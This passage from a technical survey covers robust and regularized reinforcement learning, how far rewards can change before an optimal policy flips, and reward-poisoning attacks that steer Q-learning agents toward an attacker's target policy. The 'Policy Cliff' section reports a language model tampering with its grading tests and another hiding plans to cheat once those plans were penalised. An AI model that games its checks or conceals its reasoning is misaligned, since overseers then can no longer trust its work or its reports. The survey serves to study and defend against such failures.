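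With a KL penalty, almost any reward change moves the policy a little, because the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in their Q-values. With the L2 penalty, by contrast, the policy for the machine stays at always running for all small radii.

### The claims for maximum entropy

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds the Shannon entropy of the policy to the reward. Researchers had long observed that the resulting policies cope well with disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine prove this for reward changes by showing that the entropy objective equals the worst-case return over a policy-dependent set of reward functions. The set limits reward changes only on average over the states the policy visits, so an adversary can make large changes in a few states and small ones elsewhere.

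In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, the entropy objective selects the same policy as the KL penalty, but its value is 2.313. The policy earns only 1.731 under the original rewards, so the set cannot contain them. Brekelmans and colleagues show more generally that with Shannon entropy, the worst-case changes never lower a reward. Eysenbach and Levine themselves write that the method is not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on.

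Measuring entropy relative to the uniform policy brings the original rewards into the set. It turns the entropy bonus into a KL penalty by subtracting $\ln A$, here 0.693, at every step. The optimal policy doesn't change, but the floor falls to 1.620. The change also settles a dispute about regularization strength. Eysenbach and Levine had argued from the Shannon set that more regularization could make a policy less robust. With the KL penalty, more regularization enlarges the set, though it also lowers the floor.

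Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove the most general of these results. They let the adversary choose any reward function $r'$ but charge it for moving away from $r$. For a convex penalty $\Omega$ with weight $\varepsilon$,

$$\max_\mu\big[\langle\mu,r\rangle-\varepsilon\,\Omega(\mu)\big]=\min_{r'}\Big[\max_\mu\langle\mu,r'\rangle+\varepsilon\,\Omega^*\Big(\frac{r-r'}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big],$$

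where $\Omega^*(y)=\max_\mu[\langle\mu,y\rangle-\Omega(\mu)]$ is the convex conjugate, which sets the price. The result covers penalties on the visits as well as on the policy, and it extends to methods that imitate an expert without any given reward.

Husain and colleagues stress that the regularized policy is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the adversary's reward function. This is true but weaker than it sounds. In the two-action example, both of the adversary's rewards are 1.620, so every policy is optimal for them. The regularized policy's performance across the other possible rewards sets it apart.

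Eysenbach and Levine's earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a converse. For any set of reward functions, maximum-entropy training on some single reward function produces a robust policy. The proof uses the reward function $\ln\pi^*(a|s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the robust policy itself, so one has to solve the robust problem before writing down this reward function.

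The experiments on rewards give limited support. Eysenbach and Levine trained agents on four simulated control tasks and scored them with the worst-case reward from their theorem, $r-\ln\pi$. Only maximum-entropy training did well. But the expected value of that reward is the entropy objective, so the test mostly confirms that the training maximized its own objective.

Husain and colleagues ran a more independent test with soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm. They trained it on a simulated pendulum, adding about 5 to every reward of −5 or less so that poor positions looked better than they were, and then measured the true reward over 1,000 episodes. Some entropy regularization gave better results than none, but an entropy weight of 1 hurt performance. The pattern was the same for a simulated running robot, where a weight of 2.5 hurt performance. The theory does not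 predict the best weight, and the researchers tested only one kind of reward change per task.

For changed transitions, Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on the worst-case objective. To obtain it, one has to train on a different, pessimistic reward function,

$$\bar r=\frac1T\ln r+\mathcal H[s'|s,a],$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $\mathcal H[s'|s,a]$ is the entropy of the next state. The original rewards must be positive, and computing the entropy term generally requires a model of the environment. The set of transitions is also unusual, and Eysenbach and Levine concede that the method may not be robust for more conventional sets such as KL balls.

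Maximum-entropy training did better in experiments than the theorem would lead one to expect. In one task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole that was moved to the worst position a search could find. Maximum-entropy and standard training both succeeded almost always for small displacements, but at 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still worked. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one. In a pushing task with a mid-episode disturbance, only the policy trained with the largest entropy weight tested could handle large disturbances, so a small bonus added for exploration may not be enough.

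### Penalizing the values as well

If the transitions are uncertain too, Nature's damage depends on what the next states are worth, so the penalty must depend on the values. Derman and colleagues place an L2 ball of radius $\alpha_r$ around the rewards in each state and another of radius $\alpha_P$ around its transition probabilities. The worst case over both balls gives the twice regularized operator

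$$(Tv)(s)=\max_{\pi_s}\Big\{\sum_a\pi_s(a)\Big[r_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'|s,a)v(s')\Big]-\|\pi_s\|_2\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\alpha_P\|v\|_2\big)\Big\}.$$

The new term can upset convergence. If each of $S$ values changes by at most $\delta$, the norm $\|v\|_2$ can change by $\sqrt S\,\delta$, so the operator is sure to be a contraction only if

$$\alpha_P<\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt S}.$$

For the two-state machine this limit is 0.079. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.99, it is about 0.001.

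A second condition ensures that raising a value never lowers the result of an update. Derman and colleagues state it as a minimum over non-negative unit vectors and say that its meaning is unclear. This minimum equals the smallest nominal probability of any transition out of the state, because a unit vector with a single non-zero entry picks out one probability and no other non-negative unit vector gives a smaller value. If any transition is impossible, the permitted radius is zero. The condition therefore fails for a maintained machine, which never breaks, and in a typical grid world, where an agent can reach only neighbouring cells. Value iteration still converges under the first condition, but the proof that the result is an optimal policy no longer applies.

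There is a more basic fault in the balls. They limit the size of the changes but do not require each row of the changed matrix to sum to 1, so they can contain matrices that are not transition probabilities at all. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, call the assumption unrealistic and require the changes in each row to sum to zero. The norm $\|v\|_2$ then gives way to

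$$\kappa_2(v)=\min_\omega\|v-\omega\mathbf 1\|_2,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. This quantity measures how much the values vary between states. The correction matters because adding a constant to every value increases the old penalty, even though no shift of probability between states could exploit it.

To see the size of the error in the machine example, suppose the owner always maintains the machine, the rewards are exact, and only the transitions out of the working state are uncertain, with a radius of 0.05. The original formula gives a worst-case value of 4.98, but this requires "probabilities" of 0.963 that the machine keeps working and −0.033 that it breaks, which add up to 0.93 instead of 1. With the corrected formula, the worst case is a breakdown probability of 0.035, and the value is 7.75. Kumar and colleagues also show how to keep impossible transitions impossible,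 which returns the value to 8. Their formulas still need a radius small enough to avoid negative probabilities.

### How much time the penalty saves

Derman and colleagues timed the methods on a 5 by 5 grid with two goals, worth 1 and 10. Evaluating a policy took 0.008 seconds without robustness, 0.02 seconds with the two penalties and 54.8 seconds with a robust method that solved an optimization problem at every step. The penalties and the robust method gave the same values. Finding an optimal policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalties and between 98 and 119 seconds with the robust method. The robust method used general-purpose optimization, so the 2,740-fold difference in evaluation time overstates the penalties' advantage over specialized algorithms. The corrected penalty keeps most of this speed advantage, since Kumar and colleagues prove that robust value iteration with L1 or L2 balls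 has the same time complexity as ordinary value iteration.

The extended paper also adds the penalties to Q-learning, which needs no model of the environment, and to a neural-network version of Q-learning. On three standard control tasks, a learning step took about 0.8 milliseconds with the penalties, 7.7 with the robust method and 0.25 with ordinary training. When Derman and colleagues changed physical properties such as gravity after training, the penalized agents, tested over five random seeds, generally did about as well as the robust ones and better than the ordinary ones.

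The penalty's worst-case meaning is unlikely to explain these gains. The tests used the same radii for every state-action pair and let Nature choose separately for each pair, so the penalty was the same for every action. It amounted to subtracting the same small constant from every reward, which can change the best policy only by making long episodes less attractive. The improvement may therefore come from a side effect on training, and a test with different radii for different actions would be more informative.

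## How much the rewards can change before the optimal policy does

Training on slightly different rewards can produce a different policy, even with a regularizer that protects the policy's return against reward errors. When the transitions are known and the rewards change once and then stay fixed, one can calculate exactly how much the rewards can change before a policy stops being optimal. The policy is optimal for every reward function that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. The stability radius is the distance from the nominal rewards to the nearest reward function at which one of these inequalities fails.

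### The rewards under which a policy is optimal

A deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal if an agent cannot raise its return from any state by taking a different action once and then returning to $\pi$, because the values of $\pi$ then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, this requires checking only $S(A-1)$ deviations, although there are $A^S$ deterministic policies.

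Let $\mu_s$ be the discounted visits of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. Let $\mu_{s,a}$ be the visits of an agent that starts in $s$, takes action $a$ once and then follows $\pi$. The policy is optimal exactly when

$$\langle \mu_s-\mu_{s,a},\,r\rangle\ge 0\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

For an optimal policy, the left-hand side is the action gap. The visits depend on the transitions and the policy but not on the rewards, so each condition is linear in $r$. Together the conditions define the policy's optimality region.

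Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived such conditions in order to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They considered rewards $R$ that depend only on the state. If one relabels the actions so that $\pi$ always takes $a_1$, and writes $P_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, their condition is

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ge 0\quad\text{for every } a.$$

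A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so behaviour alone cannot identify the rewards. Later work, including *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), therefore tries to compute the whole set of rewards compatible with the observed behaviour, called the feasible reward set.

The machine from the earlier sections needs rewards that depend on the action as well, a version that Oh and Kim write out. Let $x$ be the reward for running, $m$ the reward for maintaining and $b$ the reward in the broken state. Always running is optimal exactly when

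$$x+0.09\,b\ge 1.09\,m.$$

At the nominal rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.872. If the rewards depended only on the state, running and maintaining would give the same reward. Running would then be optimal only if the reward for a broken machine were at least as high as for a working one.

### Changes that never matter

Some reward changes preserve the optimal policy however large they are. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number, because this multiplies both sides of each inequality. It also multiplies the action gaps and the stability radius by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues suggest defending against poisoning by designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying all rewards by ten would widen these gaps, but it helps only if the attacker's limit on each change doesn't grow as well.

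Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, as long as the total discounted number of steps is the same under every policy. But if the agent can end an episode early, adding a positive constant gives it a reason to keep going.

Potential-based reward shaping is a more general change. The designer picks any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs:

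$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The return from a given starting state changes by the same amount under every policy, so the optimal policy and all the action gaps stay the same. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng and coauthors for this method, which can speed up learning. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ is the same in every state.

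For the machine, let $\Phi$ be 0 in the working state and −5 in the broken state. Running now earns 0.55 on average, maintaining still earns 0.8, and a broken machine earns 5. Since $x+0.09b$ is still 1, running is still better by the same margin. The change of 5 in the broken state is about 85 times the machine's stability radius. A change larger than the radius therefore need not affect the policy, because the radius is only the size at which the most damaging change begins to affect it.

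### Two certificates for a bounded error

Suppose that every reward may change by at most $e$, in any combination. The return of any fixed policy then changes by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, and so do the optimal Q-values. In the worst case, the Q-value of the best action falls by this amount while that of another action rises by the same amount. Their order cannot reverse if the two movements together are smaller than the gap. A policy is therefore stable if

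$$e<\frac{(1-\gamma)\times\text{smallest action gap}}{2}.$$

The machine's gap is 0.117 and its discount factor is 0.9, so this certificate guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same for reward errors up to 0.0059. Zhang and colleagues use the same threshold for attacks that keep changing while the agent learns.

One can get the exact radius from the inequalities. The reward change that does most to close a gap lowers each reward by $e$ where $\mu_s-\mu_{s,a}$ is positive and raises it by $e$ where this difference is negative. It reduces the gap by $e$ times the sum of the absolute differences in visits, which is the L1 distance between the two sets of visits. The exact radius is therefore

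$$\rho=\min_{s,\;a\ne\pi(s)}\frac{\text{gap}(s,a)}{\|\mu_s-\mu_{s,a}\|_1}.$$

For the machine, only one deviation is possible: maintaining once and then running for ever.

| Pair | Always run | Maintain once, then run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, run | 9.174 | 8.257 | 0.917 |
| Working, maintain | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Broken | 0.826 | 0.743 | 0.083 |

The absolute differences add up to 2, so the radius is $0.1174/2=0.0587$. The most damaging change of this size sets the rewards to 0.9413 for running, 0.8587 for maintaining and −0.0587 for a broken machine. Always running and always maintaining are then both worth 8.587. With any larger error of this kind, the owner should maintain the machine.

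The exact radius is ten times the simple one because the two plans collect mostly the same rewards. Lowering the reward for running by $e$ reduces the value of running now by $9.174e$ and the value of maintaining once by $8.257e$, since the owner goes back to running afterwards. The simple certificate allows for the gap to narrow by $20e$, with one Q-value falling by $10e$ while the other rises by $10e$. No single change in the rewards can cause both here, and the gap actually narrows by at most $2e$.

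In any MDP, the L1 distance lies between 2 and $2/(1-\gamma)$. It is at least 2 because the deviation includes one visit that $\pi$ never makes, and the two sets of visits have the same total. It reaches the upper limit if the deviation leads to a future that shares no state-action pair with the original one, as in an irrevocable choice between a job paying 1 per step and another paying 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap between the jobs is 1, and errors of 0.05 per step can close it, which matches the simple certificate. Given the range above, the simple certificate understates the tolerable error by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. This limit is 10 for the machine and would be 1,000 at a discount factor of 0.999.

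The exact radius depends on each deviation's gap divided by its L1 distance, so the action with the smallest gap does not always determine it. A deviation with a gap of 0.1 and a distance of 2 tolerates errors up to 0.05, while one with a gap of 0.5 and a distance of 20 tolerates only 0.025. Computing the simple certificate requires only the Q-values, but computing the exact one also requires the transition probabilities to calculate the visits. If two actions tie for best in some state, both certificates are zero.

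When reward changes are measured in a different norm, the dual of that norm replaces the L1 distance. If the sum of the absolute changes is limited, dividing the gap by the largest single difference in visits gives a radius of 0.117 for the machine. If the Euclidean length of the change is limited, the radius is 0.086.

Max-min planning can still select the nominal policy when the possible errors exceed the radius, as it did for the machine with equal errors of 0.1.

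### A robust region for each target policy

An attacker usually wants the learner to adopt a particular policy, so the learner may be safer than the general radius suggests. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) studies an attacker who falsifies the costs that a Q-learning agent receives. The attacker always reports the same false cost for a given state-action pair, which the paper calls a stealthy attack. Learning then converges to the Q-values for the false costs.

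Huang and Zhu define a robust region around the true costs, and an attacker whose falsified costs stay inside it cannot obtain the target policy. The region's radius is $1-\gamma$ times the distance from the true Q-values to the nearest Q-values for which the target policy is optimal. With distance measured by the largest change in any entry, the machine's radius for a target of always maintaining is $0.1\times0.0587=0.0059$. This equals the simple certificate because there is only one other policy. A target that changes the action in several states can have a larger region, since the attacker has to close the largest relevant gap, not just the smallest.

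Like the simple certificate, the region is conservative. An attack on the machine has to be ten times larger than the region's radius to succeed. Huang and Zhu also give exact linear inequalities for the false costs. With these, finding the smallest successful attack is a convex optimization problem for common measures of attack size. Their follow-up chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the learner can use the robust region to assess its own safety, and the attacker can use it to see whether a goal is attainable. However, only the attacker knows the target policy, so the learner has to guess it.

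### Sensitivity analysis before reward poisoning

Operations researchers asked how wrong an estimate could be before the optimal policy changed long before anyone studied poisoned rewards. They usually changed a parameter and solved the problem again. *Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* explains that standard methods fail for sequences of medical decisions because they would require evaluating every possible sequence, typically trillions of them. When the rewards are uncertain, the optimality inequalities avoid this because they only require checking single-action deviations.

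*Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters* (Tan and Hartman, 2011) uses these inequalities to calculate how far off a cost estimate can be while the policy stays optimal. The method allows one uncertain parameter to affect many rewards. For example, the cost of placing an order applies at every stock level. In the paper's example, a shop can store three items and sells zero, one or two per period with equal probability. The estimated ordering cost is \$40, and the estimated penalty for a customer who has to wait is \$100. With these estimates, the best policy is to restock to three items whenever one or none is left.

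If only the ordering cost is wrong, the policy stays optimal as long as the true cost is no more than 46% lower or 4% higher. If only the penalty is wrong, the true penalty can be up to 3% lower or any amount higher. When both can be wrong, the paper gives a tolerance of 2%, or 1% if the errors can also differ between stock levels. Its tables give about 1.7% and 0.9%, so the rounded tolerances are slightly too high.

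Small errors can be inexpensive even when the stability radius is small, as it is here. The limit comes from the decision to reorder when one item is left. Failing to reorder once in that state costs \$0.85, out of a total expected profit of about \$858. A shop that never reordered in that state would lose at most \$8.50, because the discounted number of visits to a state cannot exceed 10.

Reporting a separate range for each parameter can mislead. In the machine example, running stays optimal if its reward alone falls to 0.872, or if the reward for maintaining alone rises to 0.917. If the first falls to 0.9 and the second rises to 0.9, both are still within their ranges, but running is no longer optimal. Oh and Kim note that standard linear programming software has this limitation because it analyses each reward separately.

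Their geometric traversal algorithm, which finds every policy that is optimal for some possible reward function, therefore uses the full inequalities. It starts with one policy's optimality region and reverses one inequality at a time while keeping the others. If a linear program finds a possible reward function just beyond that boundary, the algorithm solves the MDP for it and adds the resulting policy to its list. In the machine example, reversing the single inequality gives the policy of always maintaining it. The algorithm also shows a designer which policy would replace the current one at each boundary, whereas the radius gives only the distance.

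### Smooth values and sudden changes of policy

The optimal return is the highest return of any policy, $\max_\pi\langle\mu^\pi,r\rangle$. Each policy's return is linear in the rewards, so the optimal return is continuous, and it changes by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ when no reward changes by more than $e$. Within the region where one policy is optimal, the optimal return is linear in the rewards, and its gradient can change only at the region's boundary.

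The optimal policy, by contrast, can change abruptly. Suppose maintaining the machine earns 0.8, a broken machine earns 0, and the reward $x$ for running the machine gradually falls. The optimal return is $x/0.109$ until $x$ reaches 0.872 and then stays at 8. As $x$ passes 0.872, where the two policies tie, the optimal policy switches from always running the machine to always maintaining it.

Huang and Zhu call it counterintuitive that, for any two policies, there are two arbitrarily close sets of Q-values, one for which the first policy is optimal and one for which the second is. A small change still may not switch a given agent's policy, because the agent's own Q-values may be far from the boundary between policies. That distance determines the robust region.

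When two policies are nearly tied, choosing the worse one loses little, as measured by the current rewards. If the reward for running is 0.871, an owner who keeps running the machine loses only 0.009. More generally, if no reward changes by more than $e$, an agent that keeps its old optimal policy loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. A sudden change of policy is therefore serious mainly if the policies differ in a way the rewards leave out, for instance if a breakdown can injure somebody.

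### The Policy Cliff

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, argues that this happens in language models. In Go, the moves matter only as a means of winning, but a language model's users read what it writes. Two answers with the same reward can differ in honesty, style or usefulness. Xu therefore treats policy stability as a safety problem in its own right.

The paper proves that the optimal policy is discontinuous in the rewards wherever two actions tie. The proof raises the Q-value of one tied action by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then uses the Bellman equation to find rewards that produce the new Q-values. No reward has to change by more than $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, so an arbitrarily small change can make either action the only optimal one. Choosing at random among tied actions does not remove the discontinuity. If $m$ actions tie, an arbitrarily small change can still move a fraction $(m-1)/m$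 of the probability to a single action.

Xu also proves that the policy is continuous in a neighbourhood where every state has a unique best action. When a language model chooses from a finite set of tokens (words and word fragments), the certificates above give the stronger result that the optimal policy doesn't change at all until the error reaches the radius.

Entropy regularization removes the jump. If $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus, Xu shows that the probability that moves between actions in any state is at most

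$$\frac{e}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the regularized policy runs the machine 76% of the time at the nominal rewards. Under the most damaging error of size 0.0587, which makes the unregularized policies tie, this falls to 49%. The bound allows a change of up to 2.9, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The smoother response also lowers the return at the nominal rewards, from 9.17 for always running to 8.91.

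A policy that changes smoothly is not stable in the sense of staying the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) fully characterize the rewards that lead to a given policy under entropy regularization. One can see the result from the form of the optimal policy, which satisfies $\alpha\ln\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The rewards must therefore have the form

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$$

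for some function $V$. Two reward functions lead to the same regularized policy only if they differ by potential-based shaping. Every other change moves the policy, even multiplying all rewards by two, so the stability radius is zero.

### Do the theorems explain language models?

Xu applies the theorems to several known failures of language models. Ties are plausible there, because training often rewards only a correct final answer, which a model can reach in many ways. Xu's model discounts later rewards, however, so two correct answers tie exactly only if they have the same length. Without discounting, correct answers of different lengths also tie, but the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the bounds becomes infinite, and one has to replace it with the maximum length of an answer.

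Xu describes a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its original version, as the most common form of regularization in practice. This penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a fixed reward of $\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{base}}(a|s)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, so the continuity result applies whenever the original model gives every token some probability. The optimal policy then changes continuously with the reward, but it can still change very quickly. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a penalty weight of 0.01, the bound rules out a complete change of policy only for reward changes below 0.00002.

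The case studies mostly concern rewards that were wrong or incomplete, which can cause bad behaviour without any discontinuity. In one, the grader checked only whether the code passed its tests, and OpenAI's o3-mini learned to tamper with them, with attempts reaching almost 80%. When training penalised visible plans to cheat, a model learned to hide them. Xu calls this an abrupt shift of the kind the theory predicts, but acknowledges that the size of the reward change is unknown. A large change in the rewards can produce a very different policy even if the policy depends on them smoothly.

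Other cases compare a model before and after training. Training for reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems from 13.6% to 28.4% but lowered the share of answers that met all the user's constraints from 16.0% to 10.5%. This fits Xu's explanation that the reward ignored the constraints. It is not evidence for or against discontinuity, because testing for that requires training on two nearly identical reward functions.

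A method for controlling the length of answers is closer to the theory. It adds a penalty of 0.0003 for each token above or below a requested length, and the trained models learned to follow the requests without losing accuracy. Xu interprets the penalty as a small tie-breaking reward, but an answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, which is not small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

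Xu's own experiment tests this most directly. Two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model were trained on the same data and differed only in a "slight modification" to the safety reward model, one of three reward models used. Their scores on several tests of safety and human values differed considerably. For a third version, Xu instead removed about 200 ambiguous prompts from the data, and the scores again changed a lot.

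The paper doesn't give the size of the change to the safety rewards, so readers can't compare it with any radius or bound. It also reports only one model for each condition. Xu notes elsewhere that results of such training commonly vary from run to run, and this variation alone might account for the differences. A convincing test would measure how much the rewards changed and repeat the training several times, both with and without the change.

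## When an attacker can steer a learner by changing its rewards

The stability radius covers reward changes that are made once and then fixed. An attacker who alters rewards during training can choose each change after seeing how the learner responded to earlier ones. Whether this works depends on how much the attacker may change each reward, and even a successful attack may be impractical if the attacker has to intervene too often.

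### What the attacker sees, changes and wants

In reward poisoning, the attacker replaces the true reward $r_t$ with $r_t+\delta_t$, but the learner still observes the true states and transitions. In the white-box setting of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker knows the MDP, the learning algorithm and the learner's current Q-values, but cannot predict random events. A black-box attacker starts without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities and has to estimate them along the way.

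An attacker who cares about only a few states can use a partial target policy, which specifies actions in those states and leaves the others open.

Researchers limit either the size of each change, to at most $\Delta$, or the total cost $C$. One huge change breaks a per-step limit but may add little to the total, and small changes that never stop eventually exceed any fixed limit on the total. With a per-step limit, Zhang and colleagues call an attack feasible if the expected number of steps on which the learner's Q-values disagree with the target policy is finite. Researchers who study total cost usually ask whether an attacker can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing fraction of $T$ episodes while keeping $C$ sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$.

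### Thresholds for Q-learning

Q-learning keeps a table with one estimated Q-value for each state-action pair. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$, the attacked agent updates a single entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\delta+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers $\alpha$ at a suitable pace. Zhang and colleagues prove that every entry then ends up within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of its true value, whatever the attacker does.

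The proof compares the agent with two imaginary copies that go through the same states and actions. One copy always receives $r+\Delta$ and the other $r-\Delta$. Each update keeps the attacked agent's Q-values between those of the copies. The copies have fixed rewards, so their Q-values converge to the true ones plus or minus $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. An attacker can reach either bound by always adding or always subtracting $\Delta$.

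The agent therefore settles on the optimal policy if $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ is smaller than the smallest action gap. This is the same simple certificate as for fixed changes, and it also holds against an attacker who keeps reacting. If the attacker wants a particular target policy, the threshold is set by the largest gap the attacker must close, as in the robust region of Huang and Zhu. Below that threshold, the attacker cannot hold the learner to the target, but the learner may not settle on the optimal policy either.

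In the other direction, Zhang and colleagues show that an attack exists whenever

$$\Delta>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\times\text{largest gap to close}.$$

The attacker picks new Q-values, raising those of the target actions by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lowering those of the other actions in the same states by the same amount, then gives the learner the rewards that produce these Q-values. A reward equals a Q-value minus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, so no reward changes by more than $\Delta$.

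Suppose an attacker wants the machine's owner to always maintain it. The gap is 0.117, so the attack must fail if $\Delta$ is below 0.0059 and can succeed if $\Delta$ is above 0.112. In the five-state corridor, where the attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left end, the thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132. When the same gap determines both thresholds, the upper one is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the lower. This ratio is 19 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 at 0.99.

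The lower threshold guarantees policy stability only in the long run. It doesn't limit how long the attacker can delay learning, so it gives no bound on regret. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the values of a fixed policy. The attack adds an error to these estimates of at most a constant times the size of the attack.

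### Between the two thresholds

Much of the gap between the thresholds arises because the attack is inefficient. At $\Delta=0.112$, the attack on the machine raises the reward for maintaining by 0.112 but lowers the reward for running by only 0.011. It also raises the reward for a broken machine by 0.053, which reduces the penalty for breakdowns and so works against the attacker. An attacker can succeed by changing each of the three rewards by slightly more than the machine's stability radius of 0.0587, in the direction that makes running less attractive.

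Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact threshold for fixed attacks is lower than their formula gives, and that solving Huang and Zhu's optimization problem yields it. This narrows the undecided range for the machine to between 0.0059 and 0.0587. No fixed change of that size makes maintenance optimal, but the theorems do not rule out an attack that changes as the agent learns.

In the corridor, every attack tested at $\Delta=0.1$ worked, even though this is below the upper threshold of 0.132. These experiments used a constant learning rate of 0.9, whereas the theorems require a rate that falls over time. Changing a reward by $\delta$ moves a table entry by $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.9 a single false reward nearly overwrites what the agent had learned for that entry. With a falling rate, the same change would have much less effect late in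 training. The tests therefore probably overstate what an attacker who reacts to the Q-values could do to a learner that satisfies the theorems' conditions.

### Why adaptive attacks are faster

A non-adaptive attack always makes the same change for a given state, action and next state, and leaves the agent to find the target states by itself. In the corridor, this can take a very long time. The target policy goes left only at the left end and right everywhere else, so an agent that has learned most of it keeps moving away from the left end, the one state where it still has to learn the target action. The agent in the experiments picked a random action 10% of the time, so it moved left by accident on 5% of its steps. At that rate, each extra state in the corridor multiplies the expected time to reach the left end by about 19.

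An adaptive attack also depends on the learner's current Q-values. It can first reward the agent for heading towards a distant target state, then teach the desired action there before moving to the next target state. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in grid worlds, the number of steps off target under this attack grows only polynomially with the number of states. The result requires few target states and a high limit on how much the attacker can change the reward at each step. In the corridor, the limit must be about 1, as large as the reward for reaching the goal.

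With that limit, the agent's Q-values disagreed with the target for an average of 30.4 of the first 100,000 steps. The non-adaptive attack needed 9,430 steps with a limit of 0.2. The different limits explain little of this gap, because even the best non-adaptive attacks improved only slightly as the limit rose. At a limit of 0.1, however, adaptive attacks were no faster than non-adaptive ones, so a tight per-step limit can slow an attack considerably even when it doesn't prevent it.

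### Why a good learner is cheap to steer

The number of steps on which the learner departs from the target policy does not determine how much the attacker must change the rewards in total. Suppose the attacker leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and lowers the rewards for other actions until the target policy is better by a margin $\varepsilon$ wherever the learner might depart from it. Each episode with a departure then adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the learner's regret, measured by the poisoned rewards. If that regret is at most $R_T$, the learner departs in at most $R_T/\varepsilon$ episodes, and the attacker changes rewards only in those episodes.

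For example, with a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes and a margin of 0.1, the attacker has to intervene in at most 1% of the episodes. It needs fewer interventions against a learner with lower regret, because that learner abandons apparently bad actions sooner. Changing the rewards for target actions would require intervening in almost every episode, since a successful attack makes the learner take them that often.

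In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) found that, under mild conditions, an attacker can teach any target policy either to a victim that plans in an already poisoned environment or to one that learns from poisoned feedback. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, Rakhsha and Radanovic (2020) reached the same conclusion for an attacker who can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

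*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) removes the assumption that the attacker knows the environment. If poisoned rewards can take any value, an attacker can lead every learner whose regret is of order $\sqrt T$ to any target policy while changing the rewards by a total of order $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. The attacker estimates the rewards but not the transitions, so it lowers the reward for each departure from the target policy enough to outweigh any later reward the departure could lead to. This can require strongly negative rewards.

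### When rewards have a fixed range

Many rewards have a natural range, such as ratings from one to five stars. Rangi and colleagues show that some attacks become impossible if every poisoned reward must lie between 0 and 1 and the attacker doesn't change the rewards for target actions.

Their example has two states, A and B, and episodes of two steps. Staying in A earns 0.25, staying in B earns 0.6, and moving between the states earns 1. The attacker wants the learner always to stay where it is, which earns 0.5 in total from A. The attacker can lower the reward for moving, but not below 0, and staying in B still earns 0.6 because it is a target action. Moving from A to B and then staying there therefore earns at least 0.6, which is more than the target policy earns.

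The theorem proves only that such cases exist. The machine is not one of them, because an attacker can make maintenance optimal by lowering the reward for running from 1 to below 0.872. The new reward can stay between 0 and 1, although this attack requires a larger change per step than one that alters all three rewards.

An attacker who can also replace the learner's actions can always succeed in the bounded setting. Whenever the learner departs from the target, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The total manipulation, counting reward changes and replaced actions, is again of order $\sqrt T$. Rangi and colleagues show that no attack can improve on this order against every such learner. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T+C^2$. If $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt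 T$, the algorithm's average regret still approaches zero, so it cannot keep following a suboptimal target.

### A test for linear MDPs

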